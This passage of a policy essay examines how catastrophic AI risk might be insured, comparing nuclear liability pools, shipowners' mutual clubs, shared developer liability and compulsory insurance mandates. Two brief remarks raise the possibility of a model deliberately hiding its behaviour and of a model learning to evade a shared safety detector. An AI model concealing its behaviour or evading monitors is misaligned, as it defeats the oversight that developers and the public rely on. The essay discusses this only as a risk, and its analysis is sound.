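No catastrophe bond for harm done by AI seems to have reached investors by early December 2026, and there is no public sign of a developer trying to sell one. The newest deals listed on Artemis' website in late November included Beazley's cyber bond but no deal from an AI company.

The consultancy EY used the phrase "AI-linked securities" in a report on reinsurance, listing them among the products that private equity firms and other investors may explore (Artemis' *Private equity and capital providers to expand reinsurance presence via AI-linked securities*). Baker thinks AI will bring opportunities for bond investors, possibly with structures that nobody has considered yet. Neither EY nor Baker described a particular deal.

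Work on catastrophe bonds for data centres has gone further. Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* reports that brokers are designing them. A manager at Zurich, a large insurer, expects such discussions to become more necessary but said the market was "not there today" (The Royal Gazette's *ILS expansion needed to meet data centre insurance demand*). *Data centre catastrophe bonds may not be the El Dorado* (Adler, 2026) explains that these bonds would insure data centres against natural catastrophes, such as a hurricane flooding the building. They would not cover losses caused by a model running inside it, such as the shutdown of a power grid.

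## Nuclear liability pools as a comparison

When American power companies began planning nuclear reactors in the 1950s, no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with pooled insurance, payments shared among reactor owners and a cap on liability. Trout and others treat this arrangement as a precedent for AI.

### Why reactors needed their own law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but they hesitated because they could not buy enough insurance. Insurers had no accident record to help them set a price and only a few reactors to spread the cost across. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how insurers pooled their money in 1956 to offer $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million,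 but even $60 million was far less than a serious reactor accident could cost.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money to the pool's $60 million and capped the industry's liability for any one accident at the total. Congress wanted to guarantee some money for victims and remove the threat of ruinous lawsuits. In 1966 Congress also made it easier to claim for serious accidents by letting victims do so without proving that anyone had been careless. They would still have to prove their loss and that radiation had caused it.

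In 1965 Congress began reducing the government's share as the pool's cover grew. In 1975 it shifted much more of the burden to the industry by requiring the owner of every large reactor to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any of them. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so these promises totaled $400 million. With the $160 million the pool then offered, they made up the whole $560 million, and the government no longer owed anything under the Act for large reactors. Congress has since raised the payment per reactor several times, and in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

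### Who pays after an accident

The law requires each large plant to carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. This is now $500 million per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If damages exceed that, the owners of 95 reactors pay premiums after the fact, called retrospective premiums. The federal regulations in force in August 2026 (eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*) limit these to $158 million per reactor for each accident, and to $24.7 million in any one year. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to $165.9 million per reactor.

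The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry's liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to compensate victims for the rest.

| Who pays | $1 billion accident | $200 billion accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance pool | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | $500 million ($5.3 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($165.9 million per reactor) |
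| Congress, or the victims themselves | Nothing | $183.7 billion |

After the $1 billion accident, the owners could pay their share within a year. After the $200 billion accident, the yearly limit would spread their payments over about seven years. The two layers would cover only 8% of the damage, and a federal court would have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first. In both cases, the owner of the failed reactor would pay the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner.

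No reactor owner has yet had to pay one of these premiums, but the NRC has strong means of collecting them. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If an owner refuses, the NRC can pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property and eventually take away its licence.

The blogger aashishreddy argues that the shared payments give every operator a stake in the safety of every other. The stake is real but small. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Suppose that one in ten of these accidents caused $200 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $100 million a year, divided like this:

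- The insurance pool would pay $250,000.
- Reactor owners would pay $7.9 million, or about $83,000 per reactor.
- Congress or the victims would bear the other $92 million.

Together, the owners would have about 30 times the insurers' financial incentive to prevent the worst accident. But the owner of a single reactor would save only about $41,000 a year if the whole industry halved the risk.

### How the pool inspects plants and sets premiums

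American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) runs the pool and is the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States. In 2019 it had 23 member companies, each taking an agreed share of premiums and claims. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but reactor owners must buy ANI's cover or show that they can pay in some other way. The new AI exclusions came with no such requirement.

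According to Trout, who draws on research by John Gudgel, ANI's specialist engineers regularly inspect plants and send the owners their reports and recommendations. Because ANI has no competitors, it doesn't have to worry that another insurer will benefit from its work. It may also influence plants before construction. Kate Fowler, head of nuclear energy at the broker Willis Towers Watson, said in the firm's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) that insurers' engineering reviews quietly determine whether new projects go ahead. Her firm advises such projects, so it has an interest in making the reviews sound important.

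ANI bases its premiums on a reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history. To rate operating history, its underwriters compare each reactor's radiation releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of all the others. They lower the premium for a good rating and raise it for a bad one. But size and location usually affect the premium more, and an owner can do little about either once the plant is running.

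The premium is also small. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Trout expects catastrophic AI cover to cost 6% to 10% of its limit. If a bad rating raised the average nuclear premium by a fifth, the owner would pay another $220,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one experienced engineer.

ANI puts about 75% of owners' premiums into a reserve for ten years, then refunds part of the reserve depending on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of what owners had paid into the reserve in 2008. Refunds give owners another small stake in each other's safety, but a careful owner can lose its refund because of someone else's accident.

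ANI's engineers have worked on routine hazards as well as meltdowns. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of losses, and that ANI inspected plants to protect the pool's assets. One would expect this from an insurer with a policy limit, even one created to cover catastrophes. A plant that controls routine exposure well may also be better run in other ways, but the inspections don't establish that.

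By the end of 2018, ANI had also spent about $371 million investigating and defending claims, mostly on a few class actions. That is more than twice the roughly $151 million it had paid claimants. Many of the claims had no legal basis, so the spending may have been justified. But such high spending means ANI could save a good deal of money by winning lawsuits more cheaply, without making any reactor safer.

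### Whether the pool has made reactors safer

Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, traces how the government, insurers and power companies developed this system together, and considers how it affected safety. That history is good evidence that insurers took part in overseeing reactors. It is much harder to show that they prevented accidents the NRC would have missed, because large American reactors have operated under both public regulation and compulsory financial cover, with no uninsured group for comparison.

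Reactors seem to have become safer. In 2020 the NRC's ten-year trends showed that events which could have led to core damage were becoming less common in six of eight categories and were steady in the other two. But the NRC had tightened its rules, and the industry had set up a separate body to inspect plants, so either of these changes or the insurers could be responsible. Arceneaux and colleagues credit ANI's "loss control insights" with helping reactors operate safely, but ANI supplied much of the material for that part of their report.

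Premiums after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also suggest that price was not a strong safety signal. The industry's total premium rose by 13% the following year, while the pool raised its limit by 14%. Premiums rose much more later in the 1980s, but new reactors were opening and injury lawsuits were multiplying, so the increase doesn't show that ANI was charging careless owners more.

ANI gives engineers outside the government regular access to plants, and they may well find problems that others miss, but nobody has measured how many accidents this prevents.

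### What happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radioactivity, and researchers detected no health effects. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They gave families money for food and lodging, and later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

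The insurers eventually paid $71 million, including $29 million in expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. They had $140 million of cover available at the time of the accident, so other reactor owners paid nothing. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid for liability. Even an owner indifferent to its neighbours would have had a strong financial reason to avoid such an accident. The NRC later required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites. They buy this insurance from the nuclear operators' mutual.

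The accident at Fukushima in Japan was far worse. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of the plant's operator, TEPCO, but required it to have only about $1.1 billion of cover. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage above $200 billion, including decontamination, support for evacuees, replacement electricity and lost reputation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public alone exceeded $90 billion. The required cover was little more than 1% of the lower figure.

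The Japanese government created an institution to speed up payments to victims, funded by power companies with nuclear plants and by government bonds worth 5 trillion yen, or about $60 billion. In return, TEPCO had to cut its costs, accept no upper limit on compensation and cooperate with an investigation of its management. Japan had to arrange shared payments after the disaster, whereas American reactor owners had agreed to them in advance.

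Unlimited liability did not ensure that the company could pay the victims in full. But the American system would also have had trouble covering an accident of this size. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion, counting each reactor as a separate incident. Other owners would then owe almost $500 million per reactor, with up to $74 million of that due in a single year. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor each year, and that weaker companies might be unable to pay more. If the government also shut down other reactors for safety checks, their owners would have to pay while those reactors produced no electricity to sell.

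The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima show that a company's legal liability can be very different from the money available to pay it. They can't settle whether capped or unlimited liability makes operators more careful, because they had different causes and Three Mile Island faced no tsunami risk.

### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the risks they create. In the illustration above, Congress or the victims bear an expected loss of $92 million a year, or just under $1 million per reactor. That is nearly as much as a single-reactor site pays for its insurance. Horst's *The Economics of Nuclear Power* treats this kind of benefit as an implicit subsidy. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, argues that market conditions should determine insurance and safety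 without government incentives.

Supporters reply that the industry could not have started without the cap. Power companies and equipment suppliers have told Congress so since 1957, although they had an obvious interest in limiting their liability. The cost of capital gives the argument some independent support. Suppose investors set aside $183.7 billion to guarantee full payment to victims of the $200 billion accident, and required the 8% return used in the earlier pricing examples. Reactor owners would have to pay them $14.7 billion a year, or about $155 million per reactor. The subsidy therefore looks small when measured by expected annual damage, but far larger when measured by the price of a private guarantee.

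It is less clear that insurers would have refused to offer cover without the cap. A policy limit already protects the insurer, however much its customer owes. Japan required operators with unlimited liability to have cover, and they were able to arrange it. ANI's better argument is that the American system puts all the claims from an accident under one policy. If every company that supplied a pump or a valve needed its own cover, insurers might have to pay several times for the same accident, so they would offer less on each policy. Congress could raise the cap and keep much of that benefit by directing claims to the operator.

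Trout defends caps on the grounds that bankruptcy limits a company's liability anyway. A cap need not make a company less careful if it is well above what the company could pay and the company must carry insurance. This argument fits the Price-Anderson Act poorly. The $16.3 billion total is more than many owners could pay, but the owner of a single failed reactor would owe only $165.9 million of it, far less than a large power company could afford. The threat of losing the reactor probably does more than the shared payment to keep its owner careful.

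### How reactors compare with AI systems

ANI's influence depends heavily on licensing. A reactor owner that lets its cover lapse can lose its permission to operate, while a frontier developer needs no comparable licence to train or release a model. ANI can also use the NRC's regulatory record when it rates a plant, but AI insurers would have to collect much of that information themselves. Even the nuclear rules let an owner show that it has enough money of its own instead of buying insurance. No reactor owner has done so, but a developer with $223 billion in cash easily could under similar rules.

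If five frontier developers shared a $15 billion second layer equally, each would owe $3 billion after a rival's accident. Each would then have a much larger stake in the others' safety than a reactor owner has, though a developer with $223 billion in cash would need less than 2% of it to pay. But AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would be reluctant to let rivals check their work. The accident that triggered the payments could also reduce every developer's income if customers lost confidence or governments halted the use of similar models.

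Reactors also change much more slowly than AI models. Aashishreddy argues that nuclear insurers could model the risk because they had stable designs, physical limits on how a reactor could fail and data from past incidents. The point about past incidents is doubtful, since ANI says it has no significant record of losses and must rely on its underwriters' judgment. But engineers can study the same reactor for decades. The NRC uses 68 risk models, which represent all 94 operating reactors, to estimate how failures could lead to core damage. A developer may replace an AI model before anyone could finish a comparable study, and nobody yet knows how to do one for a model that might deliberately hide its behaviour.

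Even nuclear liability rules fit some new reactor designs poorly. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts, but it would need at most $74 million of liability cover and owe no retrospective premiums, because each reactor falls below the 100-megawatt threshold. Similarly, an AI rule based on the computing power used in training could miss a dangerous model if its developer had found a way to train it with less.

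Harm from a reactor is usually easier to trace than harm from AI. Inspectors can measure radiation around a plant, and the law directs claims to its operator even if a supplier was at fault. Illnesses that develop slowly are harder to trace, because scientists still can't reliably tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer. Harm from AI could be hard to trace from the start, because a criminal might combine several models with ordinary software, or run a downloaded model on a private computer that keeps no records.

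The damage from a reactor also has a rough physical limit, since a reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material and cannot copy itself. The estimates that Arceneaux and colleagues collected for the most severe accidents at American plants range from about $6 billion to $57 billion in costs outside the plant. Fukushima suggests the true limit is higher, at least if it includes the wider economic effects, but most of the physical damage there was in one region. A stolen AI model could run in many countries at once, and a biological weapon made with its help could spread far beyond where it was released.

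Finally, a reactor owner risks more of its own property than an AI developer does. A meltdown destroys an expensive power station, so its owner has a reason to be careful even without insurers or courts. An AI model could help someone attack a power grid without damaging the developer's data centres or the model itself. The developer might lose customers, or a government might order it to withdraw the model, but neither is as certain as the loss of a reactor in a meltdown.

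## Mutual insurance among AI developers

Reactor owners buy liability cover from a pool owned by insurance companies, but they insure their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout thinks a mutual of frontier developers would probably be the best way to insure catastrophic AI risks. Its members would fund it, pay each other's claims and decide which safety conditions to enforce on one another.

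### Why mutuals often prevent losses better

According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. One reason is that a mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they benefit when it pays for research that reduces accidents. If an investor-owned insurer pays for that research, its shareholders or competitors may collect much of the benefit. Members' engineers are also more likely than an outside underwriter to recognise a weak safeguard or a misleading answer. Peer pressure helps too, since a chief executive who is not swayed by a premium of 0.24% of revenue may still dislike hearing from four rivals that the company has the worst security in the group.

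This record may overstate how much mutuals improve safety, because they tend to form in industries whose companies already know each other and fear the same accidents, and such companies might cooperate on safety anyway. The nuclear liability pool also employs specialist engineers and inspects plants, even though it is not a mutual, so specializing in one industry may matter as much as who owns the insurer.

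### How shipowners insure each other

Most large shipowners get their liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutuals. Twelve clubs form the International Group and cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Marsh's *The International Group*. They compete for members but share large claims. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) gives the current layers:

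| Part of the claim | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All 12 clubs |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly reinsurers, under a contract the clubs buy together |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Extra "overspill" cover, also bought together |

Above that, the clubs share the cost again. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement*, which uses slightly older figures, puts the theoretical ceiling at $8.9 billion, though oil pollution claims are capped at $1 billion.

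Suppose a collision leaves a shipowner owing $500 million. Its club pays $10 million and the 12 clubs share the next $90 million. The other $400 million falls within the reinsurance contract, but Hydra, a captive insurer the clubs own, pays up to $103.6 million of each year's claims in that layer. If this is the year's first large claim, the clubs and Hydra pay about $204 million, or 41% of the total. Every club therefore has a reason to care which ships the others admit.

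The clubs have strong powers to act on that interest. The Shipowners' Club's *Club Rules 2026* require a ship to keep its certificate from an approved classification society, an organisation that checks whether ships are sound. The club can inspect a ship before or after admitting it, audit the company that runs it, and order changes at the owner's expense. An owner that ignores those orders loses cover for later claims until it complies, even if the fault had nothing to do with the accident. The club can also end the insurance.

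These inspections are routine. The American Club's *Introduction to the Surveys and Technical Department* explains that the club normally requires one within 30 to 60 days of a ship joining, unless the ship has recently passed one. The club may require another after an accident or a large claim, or if a port detains the ship.

The clubs have also made it harder for an owner they reject to find a more lenient insurer. When a ship applies to another club in the sharing agreement, its old club can pass on the inspection results, and the owner gives up the right to sue over their contents. The group covers 90% of tonnage and many ports refuse uninsured tankers, so it is hard for an owner to avoid the effects of a bad report by insuring elsewhere or going without insurance.

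But a club owned by its members can still exclude some losses. The same rules exclude most nuclear accidents and, with some exceptions, harm from computers used as weapons. A mutual of AI developers would have to cover the sort of loss that shipowners have chosen to leave out.

### How reactor owners check each other

NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear power companies, according to the rating agency AM Best. It aims to hold enough money to pay two losses at its full policy limit. If that money ran out, it could charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, so that they can pay such a charge.

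NEIL has its own engineers, but much of its information comes from a separate organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Power companies founded INPO in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026):

1. INPO and its 22 members write standards that often go beyond federal rules.
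2. A team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant about every two years. INPO also monitors plants' data between visits.
3. INPO gives the plant a private report and an overall numerical grade, then checks that managers have fixed the problems.
4. If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. INPO can finally suspend its membership.
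5. NEIL receives the reports and looks for problems that could affect whether a member is insurable. The results also affect members' premiums.

The people doing this work know how reactors run. INPO has about 375 staff, and roughly a third of its technical staff are on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025. NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (quoted in Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

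Camacho notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO began its work. That is weak evidence by itself, since stricter NRC rules may be the reason. A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects more directly and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These gains also help explain why members cooperate. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a safer reactor can be more profitable. AI developers would see a similar benefit from making their models more reliable, but not from delaying a release.

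Camacho argues that nuclear companies created INPO because they feared one accident could ruin the whole industry. This is more convincing than the commentator Jack Devanney's explanation, that the Price-Anderson Act had made each plant an insurer of the others. Devanney overstates the effect of shared liability, because the payment an owner then owed for an accident elsewhere was tiny compared with the cost of cleaning up its own reactor.

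### Five developers that share losses equally

Suppose five frontier developers form a mutual and share every loss equally. Developer A could take a precaution that costs $30 million a year and cuts the group's expected annual losses by $100 million. A would receive only a fifth of that saving, or $20 million, so it would lose $10 million a year by acting alone. The other four would save $80 million between them, so they would have good reason to insist that A take the precaution. They could make it a condition of membership, or the mutual could pay for it, in which case each member would spend $6 million and save $20 million.

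Without the mutual, a developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents would take the precaution unprompted, because it would save the whole $100 million. Sharing losses weakens that incentive, so the other four members have to monitor A. If they cannot tell whether A has taken the precaution, the mutual makes everyone less safe. An investor-owned insurer that covered the entire loss would also save $100 million and have just as much reason to insist on the precaution. The mutual's advantage is that A's peers are more likely to know that the precaution exists and to notice if A stops using it.

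To save $100 million a year by halving a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident, members must also expect to pay $200 billion between them if the accident happens. With a limit of $2 billion, roughly what Trout has in mind, the mutual would save only $1 million a year, too little to justify demanding a $30 million precaution.

### Making developers liable for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law that would put much more money at stake. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, with riskier developers owing larger shares. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

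Suppose that A has $50 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Halving that chance would reduce expected losses by $100 million a year, which different arrangements would divide as follows:

| Arrangement | A saves | The other four save | Victims save |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability alone | $25 million | Nothing | $75 million |
| Voluntary mutual with a $2 billion limit | $25 million | $0.8 million | $74.2 million |
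| Shared residual liability | $25 million | $75 million | Nothing |

A would refuse to spend $30 million a year on the precaution. It saves the same amount by taking it in all three cases, because it loses everything it has if the accident happens. The voluntary mutual gives the other four developers hardly any reason to care whether A takes the precaution. Under shared residual liability, each of them would save almost $19 million, and together they could afford to pay for it.

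The proposal avoids extra moral hazard here because A must run out of money before anyone else pays. Friedman is not sure this rule is right for AI. A bankrupt developer might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, or its technology might go to a less scrupulous owner. The law could instead make the other developers pay once damages passed a fixed amount. But if A paid only the first $10 billion, halving the chance of the accident would save it $5 million a year instead of $25 million. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans that A must repay, and denying government grants to a developer that triggers those payments.

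Friedman also argues that any remaining carelessness would do some good, because developers that fear a reckless competitor would watch it more closely. But being liable for developer A's accidents doesn't give the others a right to enter its offices, test its models or stop a release. Developer A has little reason to grant those rights unless it gets something in return.

Shared legal liability would give AI developers a financial reason to monitor each other, and a mutual's membership contract could give them the access to do so. Friedman expects developers facing such liability to form a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete with each other and could buy cover elsewhere. The mutual could offer basic cover to members that met minimum standards and more cover to those that exceeded them.

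Courts would still have to find the first developer liable, and Friedman concedes that the scheme would have little effect if they rarely did. If the other four developers split the bill equally, each would owe $37.5 billion. A company with Anthropic's $223 billion could pay that, but a start-up could not, and a disaster might make it hard for any developer to raise money.

### Too few members with too much in common

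Five members are easier to monitor than 100, but they cannot spread a loss very far. A $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million, compared with $20 million each in a group of 100.

Similar models make the problem worse. If thieves used one software flaw to steal models from all five developers, and each theft caused $2 billion of damage, each member would pay $2 billion, the same as with no mutual. Shipowners' clubs face this danger less often because ships rarely sink at the same time for the same reason. The clubs also pass most of their largest claims to reinsurers, who would be much more reluctant to support an AI mutual.

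Friedman replies that members would work together to make such failures less likely. A tool that detects dangerous behaviour in models costs little to copy, so a developer liable for its rivals' accidents would have a reason to give it to them. Sharing the tool could do a lot of good, but if all five members relied on the same detector, a model that learned to evade it could cause trouble at every company.

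### Trade secrets and competition law

INPO depends on companies letting outsiders see their mistakes. Under its rules, reports are confidential and members are not supposed to use what they learn for competitive advantage. That is easier to accept in an industry where many companies sell electricity in different places. Trout suggests that AI developers could lend engineers to their mutual, as power companies do to INPO, but an engineer who spent 18 months examining rivals' training methods would still remember them after returning to their own company. The mutual could hire permanent inspectors instead, but they would lack some of the current expertise that makes borrowed staff valuable.

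Competition law raises a different problem, because regulators are suspicious when rivals make decisions together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) lists output limits, agreements to divide markets and information exchanges as possible concerns. A shared standard for protecting models from theft would probably be easy to defend, but an agreement to hold back new models for another month would be much harder, even though it might prevent more harm.

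Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive in American courts, which usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The law creating shared liability could remove doubt by explicitly exempting these agreements from antitrust law. Shipping provides a precedent, since the clubs' shared reinsurance is a key justification for one of very few price-fixing agreements that the law allows, according to TradeWinds' *Britannia reinsurance expert to oversee tender programme*. An AI exemption would need limits, because five established developers could otherwise set membership conditions that a new competitor could not afford.

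### Unequal members and lenient judges

Equal shares would be unfair if one developer were ten times the size of another. The clubs instead charge by the size and type of ship. Gard's 2026 reinsurance rates are about $0.58 per gross ton for tankers carrying heavy oils and $3.15 for passenger ships. Clubs also look at members' individual records, and West P&I plans to adjust rates and terms for members with bad records.

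Friedman would estimate each developer's riskiness from measures such as computing power, model parameter counts and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so using them would encourage developers to do less rather than to be more careful, as a premium based on scale would. Rewarding care would require the kind of assessment that METR found difficult even with privileged access.

Members may also differ in their ability to pay. *P&I Clubs Law and Practice* explains that some early shipowners' clubs failed partly because members could not meet unexpectedly large demands for money. An AI mutual could copy NEIL and require collateral from financially weaker members, though this would make joining more expensive for start-ups.

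A mutual's members might inspect each other leniently, since each of them will be inspected in turn. In the five-member example, suppose all five had a similar $30 million precaution available and agreed to excuse one another from it. Each would save $30 million but bear another $100 million in losses, so they would have good reason not to agree. Leniency would be more likely if the mutual's limit kept most of those losses out of the pool, because members could then excuse each other at little cost. They could do the same with rules that would slow all of them down.

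INPO has some protection against leniency. Its board consists mainly of power company executives, but an outside advisory council reviews its work. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company fails to report. An AI mutual would have no equivalent regulator behind it. Private monitoring can also weaken public oversight. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

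### Members that leave or never join

If all members of a mutual pay equal shares, the safest has the most reason to leave. Suppose four developers each have expected losses of $100 million a year and a fifth has expected losses of $50 million. Each would pay $90 million, so the safest developer would pay $40 million a year more than its expected losses. If it left, the mutual would lose its best example of safe practice and perhaps its best inspectors. Charging by risk would solve this if the mutual could measure risk well enough for the safest member to trust the result.

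Shipowners' clubs make leaving more expensive, since a departing member may have to pay a "release call" to avoid further demands for money for the years it belonged. West has set its release call at 15% for the 2026/27 policy year. Under Friedman's scheme, a developer could not escape liability by resigning, because the law would impose it on every frontier developer.

Some AI developers may never join a mutual. Nine companies are taking part in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors, but Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. These start-ups have seen none of the benefits that older companies credit to INPO, and an AI start-up might be similarly reluctant to join a mutual founded by its larger rivals.

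### What a club of five could pay

Suppose each of the five developers paid a premium of $50 million a year and promised to pay up to ten times that after a large loss, as NEIL's members do. The promises would total $2.5 billion. Two years of premiums without a claim would add $500 million, and reinsurers might supply another $500 million, the point where Trout expects commercial cover to run out. The club could then pay about $3.5 billion, which is slightly more than shipowners can claim before their clubs start sharing the cost again, but only 0.7% of a $500 billion catastrophe.

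Even that money would make little difference to victims of a rich developer, because the developer could have paid the first $3.5 billion itself. The money would matter more if the club included a developer with few assets. The club's main value would therefore have to come from monitoring.

INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, so a similar body would cost five developers $22 million each. Reducing the club's own payouts would not justify spending that much, since halving a 0.1% annual chance of paying $3.5 billion saves only $1.75 million a year. Nuclear companies cooperated because they feared that an accident at one would hurt them all, and the same fear could justify the expense for AI developers. If a catastrophe at a rival would cut Anthropic's $1.3 trillion value by a fifth, halving a 0.1% annual chance of it would be worth $130 million a year to Anthropic's shareholders alone.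 But a rival's disaster could also send Anthropic new customers. Developers will be keener to monitor each other if they expect governments to respond to an accident by restricting all of them.

AI developers could set up an inspectorate without sharing any losses, since INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, is not an insurer. But INPO's judgments are harder to ignore because of NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer. According to the NRC, only NEIL provides the clean-up insurance that reactor owners must carry. A bad enough INPO report could therefore threaten a plant's insurance and its ability to operate. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI mutual would lose access to $3.5 billion of shared cover but could keep releasing models.

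## Compulsory insurance and proof of financial responsibility

A law could require developers to carry insurance before they train or release a frontier model. Nearly every American state makes car owners carry liability insurance, and federal law puts similar duties on companies that run reactors, oil tankers and rockets. Some of these laws require only proof of financial responsibility, so a company can go without insurance if it shows in another way that it can pay damages up to a set amount. Both requirements help victims get paid, but only compulsory insurance gives an outsider a financial reason to check how the company works.

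### What a mandate has to specify

Legislators would have to decide who must buy cover, for which harms and up to what amount. They would also have to decide which exclusions to forbid, which insurers qualify, and whether a company may rely on a captive or its own money. Trout compares two imaginary laws that answer these questions differently:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
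| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can write many | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
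| Who may insure | Any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with a strong financial rating, and no captives |

Trout expects that many insurers would sell coverage under the first law, but that the law would achieve very little. Some insurers would charge too little, and most would wait for claims instead of studying the risk beforehand. One industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group, and at worst add AI to the duties of someone already busy.

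The two laws would lead an insurer to focus on different accidents. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the yearly chances are 10% for a $50 million accident, 1% for a $2 billion one and 0.1% for a $500 billion one. Under a $100 million policy that covers all three, the insurer expects to pay $6.1 million a year, 82% of it for the smallest accident. Under a $2 billion policy that covers only the two larger accidents, it expects to pay $22 million a year. Halving the chances of those two accidents would save the insurer $550,000 a year under the first policy and $11 million under the second, which would pay for a team of specialists. But the team would mostly work on preventing the $2 billion accident, because it accounts for 91% of the expected claims under the second policy.

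The rule on exclusions matters as much as the required amount of cover. Trout thinks insurers will almost certainly exclude infrastructure failures and weapons of mass destruction if the law lets them. A developer could then satisfy a $2 billion mandate with a policy that paid nothing after an attack on the power grid. The rating requirement stops developers from meeting the mandate with cheap cover from an insurer too weak to pay a large claim.

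### Captives and a company's own money

Trout thinks that letting developers use captives, or only show that they hold enough assets, would sacrifice an "enormous" amount of the benefit, because the largest companies would insure themselves. A captive works for its parent, so it is unlikely to correct the parent's overconfidence or tell it to slow down in a race with competitors. It also sells to nobody else, so a poor financial rating would do it little harm.

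The oil company BP had bought little outside insurance when its Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Its captive insurer, Jupiter, covered up to $700 million, and the disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. BP could pay, so the lack of outside cover did not leave victims with claims against an insolvent company. It is much less clear whether an outside insurer would have made the well safer. The prospect of losing tens of billions had not made BP careful enough, and an insurer with a few hundred million dollars at stake might have done no better.

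Compulsory insurance adds to the incentive to prevent accidents mainly when the developer couldn't pay for them itself. Halving the 1% chance of the $2 billion accident is worth $10 million a year to whoever would have to pay for the accident. A developer with $223 billion would pay the full $2 billion, so it already has that incentive, and compulsory insurance would only move it to the insurer. A start-up with $100 million can lose no more than that, so halving the chance is worth only $500,000 a year to it. If the start-up has to carry a $2 billion policy, halving the chance is worth the full $10 million a year to its insurer.

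The judgment-proof argument for compulsory insurance therefore applies to the start-up but hardly to Anthropic. Trout has to show that an insurer would judge Anthropic's risk better than the company does to justify making it buy outside cover. An insurer's judgment could plausibly be better if a developer's leaders are overconfident, but METR's difficulties with Anthropic's risk report suggest that the insurer would struggle to prove them wrong.

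A compromise would let a captive qualify if it passed on a large part of the risk to outside reinsurers. If Anthropic's captive had to reinsure half of a $2 billion policy, the reinsurers would have $1 billion at stake and a reason to examine the risk.

### Who would owe the damages

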